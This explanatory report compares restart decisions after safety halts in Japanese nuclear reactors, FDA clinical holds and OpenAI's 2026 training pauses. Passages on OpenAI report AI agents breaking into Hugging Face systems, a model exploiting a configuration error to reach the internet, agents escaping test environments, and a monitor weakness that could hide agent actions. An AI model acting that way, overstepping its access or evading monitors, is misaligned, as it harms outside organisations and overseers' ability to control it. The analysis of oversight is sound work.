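# Restart approval after safety shutdowns in nuclear power and clinical trials, and its lessons for halted AI training

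## What has to be decided before a halted activity resumes

After a regulator or an operator stops a dangerous activity for safety, someone has to decide whether it may resume and on what terms. That decision is a restart approval. Nuclear and drug regulators have made such decisions for decades, but developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are newer to them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused parts of its model training twice in the second half of 2026 and both times had to decide for itself when to resume.

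The time between a halt and a restart varies widely. Reactor No. 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a nuclear plant north-west of Tokyo, was idle for nearly 14 years before its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), restarted it on 21 January 2026, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). A suspended drug trial in the United States can resume much sooner. Once the company has answered every objection, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the answer within 30 calendar days, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026, 11 days after stopping, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

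These figures do not measure the same thing. The 14 years include the writing of new safety rules, construction work and local politics. The 30 days cover only the agency's reading time, and a company may need far longer to prepare its answer. The 11 days are the time a company took to satisfy itself. To compare halts at all, one has to take the decision apart, and every restart raises the same seven questions:

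1. What did the halt stop?
2. What must someone show before the activity resumes?
3. Who bears the burden of proof?
4. Who decides, and by when?
5. Who else can block the restart?
6. Does the activity resume whole or in stages?
7. What would stop it again?

### The institutions and their terms

A reactor licence is a government's permission to build or run a particular reactor at a particular site, within the licence's design limits and operating rules. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, issues these licences, inspects the plants and can order a reactor to stay shut down.

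Japan's counterpart is the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), created in 2012. Until 2011, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) housed both the body that promoted nuclear power and the body that regulated it. The government separated them after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 led to meltdowns at three of TEPCO's reactors at Fukushima. METI's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants* describes this history, but the ministry favours restarts, so its account is also an argument for them. All Japanese plants suspended operation after the accident, and in 2013 the NRA issued stricter rules. The NRA checks existing reactors against these rules in a conformity review. In *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, Yamaguchi (2026) counted only 15 of the country's 54 reactors back in operation.

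The sponsor of a drug trial is the company or institution that takes responsibility for it. Before giving an unapproved drug to people in the United States, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The IND contains the animal data, the manufacturing details and the study plan, and it can cover several trials. A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. A complete response is the sponsor's full written answer to that order.

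Many trials also have a data and safety monitoring board of outside clinicians and statisticians. The board can look at results by treatment group while the sponsor and the treating doctors still do not know who received the drug and who received a placebo. It then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, but it cannot lift an FDA hold.

A frontier training run is the training of one of the most capable AI models of its time. The developer first trains a large network to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as writing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. During RL the model may run code and use tools, so it can do damage long before anyone releases it as a product. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the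 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No American agency licenses training runs, so a developer that pauses one has no licensing authority to ask for permission to restart it.

### How the answers differ

A halt seldom stops everything, and whatever it doesn't cover needs no restart approval. A shut-down reactor's spent fuel still needs cooling. Under a clinical hold, the sponsor may not enrol new subjects and must normally take existing patients off the drug, but the FDA can let treatment continue where patient safety calls for it. The hold may also cover only some of the trials under an IND. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a first pause that stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, while some other research resumed under new controls.

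The restart criterion is what someone must show before the activity resumes. It can be a cause-specific remedy, which corrects the defect that led to the halt. Clinical holds mostly work this way, with the FDA listing the deficiencies in a letter and the sponsor responding to them. The criterion can also be full requalification, a new review of the whole activity, often under newer and stricter rules. Japan required this of every reactor, including those the tsunami did not reach.

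AI developers have begun to borrow a third tool from older industries, the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. On 28 September 2026, three days before it restarted training, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration, so it is not evidence that the October restart was based on one.

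In both nuclear power and clinical trials, the party that wants to resume carries the burden of proof. A Japanese utility must apply to the NRA and satisfy it. A trial sponsor must answer the FDA in writing and may not resume a trial under a hold until the agency has notified it that it may proceed. OpenAI's text on safety cases also puts the burden on whoever wants to continue training, but that party and the people who judge its case work for the same company.

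At the FDA, the director of the division that reviews the drug, or that person's delegate, usually makes the decision. The NRA decides for Japan's reactors, and its reviews are slow. In August 2025, twelve years after the NRA issued its rules, METI still listed reactors under examination. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides safety decisions among three bodies. An advisory group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. They face no outside deadline, and the company does not have to tell outsiders the outcome promptly. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

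Even after the official decision-maker approves a restart, others can often prevent it. In Japan, a utility needs both the NRA's approval and host consent, the agreement of the prefecture or municipality where the plant stands, to restart a reactor. Residents can also go to court. In drug trials, the ethics committee that oversees a study site can suspend research there whatever the FDA has decided, and a sponsor may abandon the trial. For AI, the outside parties are fewer and weaker. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI in November 2026, and agreements that give four independent evaluators deep access to the company's models and systems. That access lets evaluators find and publish problems, but it does not let them veto a training run.

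An activity can resume all at once or in stages, where each stage has to produce evidence before the next begins. TEPCO raised the output of its No. 6 reactor gradually and needed the NRA's final confirmation before selling power commercially. A partial clinical hold allows a similar approach in trials, for example by permitting low doses while high doses remain on hold. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI examined its research workloads one at a time, and in August it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

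The last decision, which is easy to neglect on the day of a restart, is what would require stopping again. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, an alarm forced TEPCO to halt the reactor shortly after the January restart, and a second alarm interrupted generation in March, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. In August, OpenAI set a rule for its training runs that staff should pause the activity if monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company halted again. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has since built a control that cuts off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds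 of a stop order. That control does not determine who must give the order or on what evidence.

### Two errors, and who pays for them

Whoever approves a restart can act too early or wait too long, and has to weigh one risk against the other. Let H be the harm of a serious accident after the restart, and c the loss from waiting one more month. Suppose a month of repairs and tests lowers the probability of that accident by Δp. The extra month is worthwhile only if Δp × H is greater than c. A month in which nobody repairs or learns anything is therefore pure loss, however dangerous the activity. If H is very large, it can justify a long wait for a small gain in safety.

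Nobody can fill in these numbers with much confidence. The more practical difficulty is that H and c usually fall on different people.

If a reactor restarts too early and has an accident, the people living nearby bear much of the harm. About 160,000 people fled from Fukushima, and Yamaguchi reports that some areas remain unlivable. The operator has to pay for compensation and decommissioning, but residents can lose their home towns. The cost of a long halt falls mainly on electricity customers and on a country that must import fuel. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reports that TEPCO's bills were at least 10% higher than those of two utilities that had restarted more reactors. That gap probably overstates what customers paid for the halt, since utilities differ in other ways. TEPCO had also set its rates on the assumption that reactors No. 6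 and No. 7 would run, which suggests that the company absorbed part of the cost.

In a drug trial, the participants bear the risk of an early restart. A long hold harms patients who lose access to a drug that was helping them, future patients who get it later, and the sponsor's finances. The harm to future patients is the hardest to count. A participant who dies after a restart is a known person with a case report, but nobody can identify the patients who die because a good drug arrived a year late. A regulator that answers to the public will tend to give more weight to the participant's death, which gives it a reason to err on the side of waiting.

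The incentives are reversed when an AI developer judges its own restart, because the company bears most of the cost of waiting (c) but only part of the possible harm (H). OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An escape from a training environment, however, can hurt organisations that never agreed to the risk, and The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Competition adds to the pressure to restart. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic might now release models on different timelines just as both prepared to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic considered a pause of its most capable models unnecessary if its safeguards held. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping when proceeding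 would pose an unacceptable safety risk. That commitment may well be sincere, and the two pauses count in its favour, but OpenAI still decides when the risk has become acceptable again.

### Why a restart is not a first licence

American drug law treats restarting a halted trial differently from a new application. A new IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. After a clinical hold, the trial stays suspended until the FDA allows it to resume, even if the agency does not respond within a set time.

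Unlike a first licence, a restart decision comes after the operator has spent the money to build the plant. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa already has its reactors, and it now also has a seawall 15 metres above sea level and several backup power sources. Past spending doesn't justify running an unsafe plant, but it does legitimately change the comparison. The benefits of running a finished reactor have to outweigh only its remaining costs, so a restart can make sense where building the same plant today would not. At a hearing, however, this argument sounds much like a mere wish to recover the investment.

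People may also depend on the halted activity. Tokyo's power supply repeatedly ran tight in summer and winter while No. 6 stood idle, and patients in a suspended trial may have no other treatment. A model still in training has no customers, so halting it affects few people outside the company and its investors. The case for a quick restart is weaker for AI training than for a clinical trial, unless one thinks a delay would let a less careful developer take the lead.

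The restart decision also has to consider evidence that the halt has produced. METI admits that the industry believed in a "myth of safety" before Fukushima. The accident showed how a reactor loses its cooling when water submerges the power sources, and the 2013 rules address that failure. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own test environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, The Tribune reported, and the company made repairs before it resumed.

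Repairing a flaw makes the system safer, but discovering it late suggests that others remain. OpenAI says its testers found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, but the company was testing its own defences. In an earlier pilot review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

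A long halt can also make old evidence outdated. Pumps and valves age even when they aren't running, and operators retire. TEPCO planned to shut No. 6 down again soon after starting it, to check how nearly 14 years of disuse had affected the equipment.

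## How Japan reviews an idled reactor

Most of Japan's reactors shut down for the regular inspections required of commercial reactors in the months after the March 2011 accident, and their owners then left them idle, according to *Japan*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 ran until 26 March 2012 and Tomari 3, in Hokkaido, until 5 May, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026). These reactors had no particular defect to repair, but the rules changed while they were idle.

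The NRA's commissioners drew on guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Finland, France and the United States when they wrote the new rules. They also used the stopgap checks under which two reactors at the Ohi plant had restarted in 2012. The rules took effect on 8 July 2013, and four utilities applied for reviews of ten reactors that day.

An existing reactor must meet current standards, even if it was built under older ones. This duty, called backfitting, continues after a restart. In 2019 the NRA ordered Kansai Electric Power to backfit seven reactors because of a new analysis of a possible eruption of the dormant volcano Mount Daisen. All seven had already passed the conformity review, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*.

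The 2013 rules require stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and preparations for volcanic eruptions, tornadoes, forest fires and the deliberate crash of an aircraft. They also require equipment to stop a severe accident from spreading. METI defines a severe accident as an event beyond the plant's design assumptions in which operators can no longer cool or control the core, so that the core suffers critical damage.

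### From application to commercial operation

A utility needs three approvals from the NRA: permission to change the reactor installation, approval of the construction plan, and approval of the operating safety programme. The NRA can examine all three in parallel, but the second and third depend heavily on what it decides in the first.

The installation permission covers the basic design, and much of the argument is about geology. The utility has to estimate the strongest shaking the plant must withstand, called the standard ground motion. It identifies the faults that could rupture, models the rupture and calculates how the ground would move at the site. A similar estimate for the tsunami determines how high the seawall must be and where emergency power supplies can safely stand. Reviewers also check whether any fault beneath the important buildings could move, because reinforcement helps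 little if the ground under a reactor shifts. They then examine the severe-accident measures, such as backup power and cooling. A boiling water reactor, the type that failed at Fukushima, also needs a filtered vent. In an emergency, operators would release some radioactivity through it to prevent the kind of hydrogen build-up that caused the explosions there.

The earthquake and tsunami estimates have to come first. *実用発電用原子炉及びその附属施設の位置、構造及び設備の基準に関する規則及び実用発電用原子炉及びその附属施設の技術基準に関する規則案に対する意見公募の結果及び規則の改正* (2026), a paper by the NRA's secretariat (原子力規制庁), sets out the sequence. Engineers need both estimates to fix the equipment specifications, and they need those specifications to settle the position of each pipe and the pressures, temperatures and loads around it. If the estimated shaking rises late in a review, much of that work has to start again. If the estimate is false, the rest of the application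 is worth little. The NRA stopped reviewing the Hamaoka plant in January 2026 over falsified earthquake data, as Kim reported in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*.

After the commissioners accept a draft of the review report, the public normally has a month to comment before the formal decision. The review then moves from the basic design to the construction plan, which covers individual components and the calculations behind them. The safety programme covers how the company will manage and operate the plant.

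Inspectors then check the finished work before and after start-up. The company loads the fuel, tests its equipment and withdraws the control rods until the reactor reaches criticality, the state in which the chain reaction sustains itself. Some machinery runs on the reactor's steam, so the company can test it fully only once the reactor is running. The NRA gives its final confirmation after these tests, and commercial operation begins only after that. Host consent is also necessary in practice, although JAIF notes that it is not legally binding.

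Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 shows why the last inspections come so late. TEPCO finished loading its fuel on 21 June 2025. In January 2026 a setting error stopped a control-rod alarm from sounding, which delayed the start by a day. The Japan News reported that TEPCO was then aiming for commercial operation on 26 February. After an alarm cut short the first start, TEPCO tried again on 9 February, but a small electrical leak from the generator caused a further delay, according to Nuclear News' *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026). A review of documents would probably not have found that leak. Commercial operation began on 16 April, seven weeks behind the January plan.

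### How long each part takes

The dates below come from JAIF. "Permission" is the NRA's permission to change the installation, and the intervals are rounded to whole months.

| Reactor | Application | Permission | Commercial operation | Application to permission | Permission to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | 8 July 2013 | 10 September 2014 | 10 September 2015 | 14 months | 12 months |
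| Takahama 3 | 8 July 2013 | 12 February 2015 | 26 February 2016 | 19 months | 12 months |
| Onagawa 2 | 27 December 2013 | 26 February 2020 | 26 December 2024 | 74 months | 58 months |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | 27 September 2013 | 27 December 2017 | 16 April 2026 | 51 months | 100 months |
| Tomari 3 | 8 July 2013 | 30 July 2025 | planned for 2027 | 145 months | not yet complete |
| Tsuruga 2 | 5 November 2015 | refused 13 November 2024 | none | 108 months, to refusal | none |

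Review also took up most of the second interval at Sendai 1. The World Nuclear Association dates approval of the construction plan to March 2015 and of the safety programme to May, and the reactor started in August. At Onagawa 2, approval of the construction plan took another 22 months after the permission. The reactor's owner completed the safety works over the next 34 months, and the reactor started in October 2024.

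Construction time is easier to separate from review time at Mihama 3, a reactor from the 1970s, because the NRA approved its installation changes and its construction plan in the same month, October 2016. The review had taken 19 months. Work on the safety measures took almost four years, ending in September 2020. Final approval for the restart followed in April 2021, and the reactor started that June.

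The 100 months at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 are harder to divide. The NRA seems to have approved the construction plan in September 2024, judging by the original deadline for the reactor's anti-terrorism facility, which was five years after that approval. The World Nuclear Association's date of October 2020 for both No. 6 and No. 7 fits only the deadline of No. 7, which TEPCO prepared first. The site was also under an order unrelated to earthquakes or reactor design.

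In April 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, so the company could not load a reactor there. An employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room, and TEPCO had failed to deal properly with broken intruder detectors. The order had no fixed end date. TEPCO had to correct its security, and the NRA carried out additional inspections before lifting the order in December 2023, after 32 months. These security requirements addressed a specific failure and came on top of full requalification. The NRA had already accepted the plant's earthquake assumptions, but it no longer trusted TEPCO to guard the site. TEPCO had loaded No. 7 by 26 April 2024. The order probably delayed No. 6 by less than 32 months, since that reactor's construction plan was still awaiting approval when the order ended.

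The first start of No. 6 came seven months after its fuel was loaded. Part of that time was spent waiting for the prefecture, whose assembly cleared the restart in December 2025.

### The refusal of Tsuruga 2

Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan coast, is the only reactor on JAIF's list that the NRA has refused. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, applied in November 2015. In July 2024 the NRA concluded that the reactor did not meet the standards because of an active fault beneath it. The commissioners approved the draft report on 28 August and formally refused permission on 13 November.

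Under the 2013 rules, a fault counts as active, meaning that it may move in future, if nobody can rule out that it has moved in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. The burden of proof therefore falls on the utility rather than the NRA, and a gap in the geological record counts against the plant. An NRA expert panel applied the same reasoning to the Shika plant in 2015, when it said it could not rule out activity in faults below reactor No. 1. The owner sought a review of that finding.

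One objection is that some utilities will never be able to meet this burden, even at a safe site, because geologists often date a fault by the undisturbed layers of soil above it, and builders may have dug those layers away decades ago. But if the NRA gave the plant the benefit of the doubt and was wrong, the owner could not move the reactor off the fault, whereas it could raise a seawall or add a generator to deal with other hazards. That seems a good reason to put the burden on the owner, at least for a hazard that engineering cannot reduce.

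### A deadline that stopped reactors again

The NRA let utilities restart reactors before they had built everything the 2013 rules require. Each plant needs a separate facility from which staff could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack, such as the deliberate crash of an airliner. The facility has to be well away from the reactor building (100 metres, for example) or inside a structure strong enough to survive the crash. Utilities had five years to build it.

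At first the five years ran from July 2013 for every plant. In 2016 the NRA moved the starting point to the approval of each reactor's construction plan, because engineers could not design the new facility until they had settled the design of the main plant. In 2019 the operators asked for more time because the construction had become larger and more difficult, but the NRA refused. In the chronology *「テロ対策施設」猶予期間*, 阪上 (2026), a campaigner who monitors the regulator, writes that the NRA saw no disaster or economic upheaval that would justify an extension, and thought backfitting would become impossible if deadlines kept slipping.

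The deadline proved as hard to meet as the operators had said. Eleven of the first 12 reactors subject to it missed it, according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026). Mihama 3 restarted after a halt of about ten years, but had to stop again four months later, in October 2021. Its anti-terrorism facility was ready in July 2022, and the reactor restarted that September. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 had its fuel by April 2024, and TEPCO completed the main equipment checks that June, but the deadline passed on 13 October 2025 before the reactor could restart. TEPCO began removing the fuel eight days later.

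In 2025 the operators asked for three more years at every plant. The NRA rejected that request in February 2026 because the delays did not come from events beyond the operators' control. In April, however, it agreed to start the five-year period at a later point, its final confirmation of the main plant, which roughly coincides with commercial operation. 埼玉新聞's *原発テロ対策、期限延長決定* (2026) reported the final decision in August. The deadline for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 moved from September 2029 to April 2031, according to JAIF. Onagawa 2, which would have had to stop in December 2026, gained about three years.

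Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, argued that a regulator should not enforce rules that operators cannot meet however hard they try. He said the review was "intended to improve the current situation, not deregulate." FoE Japan's *原子力規制庁向け質問事項案* (2026), a list of questions from an environmental group, calls the two decisions inconsistent, because the new starting point extends the deadline in practice after the NRA had found no grounds for an extension. The group also disputes the NRA's description of the facility as a mere backup. The alternative is portable equipment, which workers would have to move into place and connect in an emergency.

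The secretariat, 原子力規制庁, answers that a reactor without the facility already has every function it needs in a severe accident, and that the facility makes those functions more reliable. If so, the earlier shutdowns are hard to justify by immediate danger, because a reactor that is safe enough to run for five years without the facility doesn't become unsafe when the deadline passes. The shutdowns instead made the deadline credible. The secretariat uses the same reasoning to explain why reactors with expired deadlines, such as Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, get no relief. It says a second grace period could weaken operators' will to build early. A general extension carries some of the same risk, even if the old deadline was too short.

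Practical problems have persisted despite the additional time. On 26 November 2026, TEPCO disclosed that it would revise the construction schedule for the anti-terrorism facilities at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa No. 6 and No. 7 because some of the concrete had an uneven finish, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026).

### Whether the reviews are too slow

Fifteen of Japan's 33 operable reactors had restarted as of July 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association. Utilities and forecasters had expected much faster progress. In July 2016 the Institute of Energy Economics, a Japanese research body, estimated that 19 reactors could restart by March 2018. Only five had returned to commercial operation by then.

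Critics blame the NRA for slow reviews. The NRA says utilities filed weak applications and took a long time to improve them. JAIF's dates allow a partial test of these claims. For the 18 reactors that have received permission, the median time from application to permission is 42 months. Seven took less than 20 months, so the rules do not by themselves make a review take a decade. The owners of Sendai 1 and Tomari 3, both pressurised water reactors, applied on the same day under the same rules, but Sendai 1's review took 14 months and Tomari 3's took 145.

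That gap suggests that the differences came from the sites and each company's evidence, which favours the NRA's side of the argument. It isn't proof, because the NRA also chose where to assign its reviewers, and a utility at the back of the queue could lose years through no fault of its own. Tsuruga 2 supports the NRA more directly, since the agency interrupted that review twice over errors in the company's geological documents. Hamaoka does too, but falsified data is an extreme case and weak evidence about ordinary applications.

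The dates don't show how much of the time was spent waiting for the regulator and how much waiting for the applicant. The FDA's 30-day clock starts only when the agency receives a complete response, so the agency is plainly responsible for a late decision. In Japan, the total includes both the months a utility spends drilling new boreholes or revising calculations and the months the regulator takes to review its file. Because these are not timed separately, each side can blame the other for nearly the whole delay.

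The NRA concedes part of the complaint. Its annual report, 原子力規制委員会 (2026), lists more efficient and predictable reviews among the agency's unfinished tasks. An IAEA team that visited in early 2026 praised the NRA's transparency but recommended that it match the strictness of its procedures more consistently to the importance of each safety issue, above all in licensing. The NRA has begun to discuss changes to its licensing system with the operators.

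Faster reviews would bring back fewer reactors than the complaint suggests. Five of the 15 restarted reactors took at least nine months longer to get from permission to commercial operation than from application to permission. The NRA gave Takahama 1 permission in 13 months, but the reactor took another 88 months to return to commercial operation. Of the 18 reactors still idle, eight have owners who never applied for permission, three have permission but have not restarted, and one was refused by the NRA. Two more are at Hamaoka, whose owner withdrew its applications in September 2026. The other four are waiting for the NRA's permission, and each of their applications is more than 12 years old.

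## How the FDA lifts a clinical hold

Unlike Japan's reactor reviews, the FDA's procedure for restarting a drug trial separates the regulator's time from the applicant's. The core rules take up about two printed pages in the FDA's *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), which is section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Two FDA centres apply these rules through their own staff manuals. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), which handles most drugs, uses *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER), which handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies, uses *SOPP 8201* (2026).

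### Grounds for a hold

Phase 1 trials are the first tests of a drug in people, usually in small groups. The FDA may hold one for any of five reasons:

- Participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The doctors running the trial lack the training or experience for it.
- The investigator brochure, which summarises the evidence on the drug for those doctors, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
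- The IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. Some exceptions apply.

Phase 2 and phase 3 trials are larger and test whether the drug works. The FDA may hold them for the same reasons, and also if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives", because such a trial would expose patients to risk without showing whether the drug works.

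The FDA can impose a hold even when the drug doesn't look dangerous. It may stop a study without adequate controls because the study draws patients away from a better-designed trial, or because another drug for the same patients shows a better balance of benefit and risk. In those cases the agency normally blocks only new enrolment, and people already taking the drug can continue.

### The order and the written reasons

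The FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000), a guidance document for companies, reports that these talks resolve most potential holds, especially those about inadequate patient monitoring.

CBER may impose a hold without first discussing it with the sponsor if the sponsor has already stopped its own trial for safety and is investigating why. Once the hold is in place, only the FDA can end what began as a voluntary pause.

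CDER lets only division directors and acting directors impose or lift a hold, although the regulation would allow a delegate to approve the restart. The FDA can first notify the sponsor by telephone, with a brief explanation, but must send a letter within 30 days. Both centres' manuals require the letter to give the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor should take. Reviewers may add other comments but must mark them as separate from the hold, so that the sponsor knows what it must answer to restart.

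Sometimes the sponsor doesn't get the whole explanation. A trial may depend on a supplier's confidential file, such as one about a component of the product. If that file is deficient, CBER tells the sponsor only the general subject of the problem and sends the details to the supplier. The sponsor then has to wait for the supplier to answer the FDA, and must include a signed letter from the supplier in its own submission.

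### The sponsor's response

The FDA allows a trial to resume when the sponsor corrects the deficiencies cited or "otherwise satisfies the agency" that the trial can proceed. The second option lets a sponsor answer an objection with evidence instead of changing the trial. If the FDA objects to an impurity, for example, the sponsor can either remove it or provide evidence that it is harmless at the planned dose.

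Either way, the sponsor has to send a complete response. At CDER, a response is complete if it addresses every deficiency in the hold letter, even if it doesn't resolve them all, so a sponsor can start the 30-day clock with an argument that reviewers later reject. CBER's current definition gives its staff more discretion, because a response is complete only when CBER considers it adequate for a decision.

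An incomplete response leaves the hold in place and doesn't start the FDA's 30-day review clock. CDER is supposed to tell the sponsor what is missing within 14 days, while CBER allows itself up to 30. If a sponsor sends CBER a response that lacks one test result, learns this on day 30 and supplies the result ten days later, the FDA's answer isn't due until day 70, even though the agency has met every deadline. Amending a complete response during the 30 days can also delay the answer, because the division may either review the amendment in the time left or start a new 30-day period.

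After its review, the FDA can lift the hold, continue it, or replace it with a partial hold that lets some of the work proceed. It must give its decision and reasons in writing.

A sponsor can correct everything in the original letter and still remain on hold, because both manuals allow the FDA to continue a hold over new deficiencies that reviewers find in the response. Some such power is hard to avoid. If a sponsor fixes a toxicity problem by changing the dosing schedule, the new schedule may create a problem that nobody could have listed in the first letter. But neither manual limits new objections to problems that the sponsor's changes created, so a reviewer can also raise something that the FDA missed the first time.

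Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, complained in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that sponsors end up supplying the equivalent of a small marketing application just to run more tests. He said that some trials never come off hold after "three or four or five rounds of questions". Under CDER's manual, however, reviewers should generally not raise deficiencies that belong in the later review for marketing. Scheineson is in private practice and gives no numbers, so his account shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

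### What silence means

A new trial can start after 30 days if the FDA has not responded, but a held trial stays on hold until the agency lifts the hold. If the FDA misses its deadline for answering a sponsor's complete response, its staff must telephone the sponsor to explain the delay and discuss how to finish the review.

Until the late 1990s, the FDA had no deadline for answering a sponsor's request to lift a hold, and the terms of some holds let the sponsor restart as soon as it had made a correction. Congress imposed the present 30-day limit in 1997. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) wrote that limit into the agency's regulations and deleted the option to restart without notice. The agency reasoned that a problem the sponsor could fix without the FDA checking the result didn't call for a hold in the first place.

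For a new trial, the default puts pressure on reviewers. A reviewer who still has a serious question on day 29 can either let the trial begin or recommend a hold. A hold is reversible and an injury may not be, so a cautious reviewer will choose the hold, even if two more weeks of discussion would have answered the question. According to Pink Sheet, sceptics suspect that the agency asks late questions to buy time. In 2023 two members of Congress complained that CBER was imposing holds over issues it might have resolved by talking to sponsors. Peter Marks, then CBER's director, blamed a growing number of trials, inexperienced sponsors and incomplete applications, but he also cited his centre's workload. CBER's manual now asks staff to send questions by day 21 where resources allow.

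Once a hold is in place, the pressure shifts to the sponsor. It keeps paying for staff and trial sites during the hold, so it has a strong reason to send a thorough answer quickly. It also has a reason to accept a demand it considers unnecessary, because contesting it could add another round of review. The FDA has much less to lose from missing its deadline to reply. Under commitments tied to the fees that companies pay for reviews, the agency aimed to answer 75% of complete responses on time in fiscal year 1998 and 90% from 1999 to 2002. A reviewer short of time can also meet the deadline by continuing the hold, as long as the letter gives reasons.

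On balance, it seems fair to treat the FDA's silence as permission for a new application but not after a hold. When a new application arrives, nobody has identified a particular danger, and the FDA can still impose a hold later if one appears. After a hold, the agency has named a reason why the trial should not proceed, and it would make little sense to expose patients to that problem because a reviewer was overworked. But when the FDA is late, patients who need the drug also wait, and they cannot enforce the deadline.

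Reforms proposed in 2026 could widen the gap by making trials quicker to start. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes a proposed pilot in which approved research institutions would help prepare applications for first-in-human trials, and the FDA would review the parts as they arrived.

### Long holds and disputes

If every trial under an IND remains on hold for a year or more, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status. Inactive status differs from termination, which requires the sponsor to end all trials under the IND and dispose of the unused drug. Before terminating an IND, the agency must normally propose termination and give the sponsor a chance to respond.

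A drug can be revived after a long hold. The FDA put Sanofi's drug fedratinib on hold in 2013. A smaller company, Impact Biomedicines, acquired it in October 2017 and persuaded the FDA to remove the hold, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). The regulation sets no deadline for a sponsor to answer a hold, so a drug can sit idle until a company thinks reviving it is worth the effort.

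A sponsor that disagrees with a hold has few quick remedies. CBER may offer a call after a hold, but only to clarify the reasons. Under CBER's manual, the sponsor may not use the first follow-up call to refute the hold, or a later call about the hold letter to discuss new data or test methods. While the trial remains on hold, the sponsor can make its case in the complete response, or ask the FDA to reconsider through the agency's ombudsman and its formal dispute resolution procedure.

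A sponsor can sue over a hold, but this is unusual. In November 2019 the gene therapy company Regenxbio asked a federal court to set aside a full hold on one of its applications and a partial hold on another, claiming that the FDA had acted without warning or a reasoned explanation. The agency lifted the hold in January 2020, according to Pink Sheet. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, since two months is also long enough for an ordinary response and review.

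### How often holds occur and how long they last

Most new applications go through without a hold. The FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* reports that CDER received 1,410 initial INDs from October 2012 through September 2013 and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of the 125 became active within a year. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason for a hold, followed by clinical and then toxicology concerns. Typical examples from the FDA are a product that does not stay chemically stable for the length of the trial, and a plan to dose every participant at once when the drug could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

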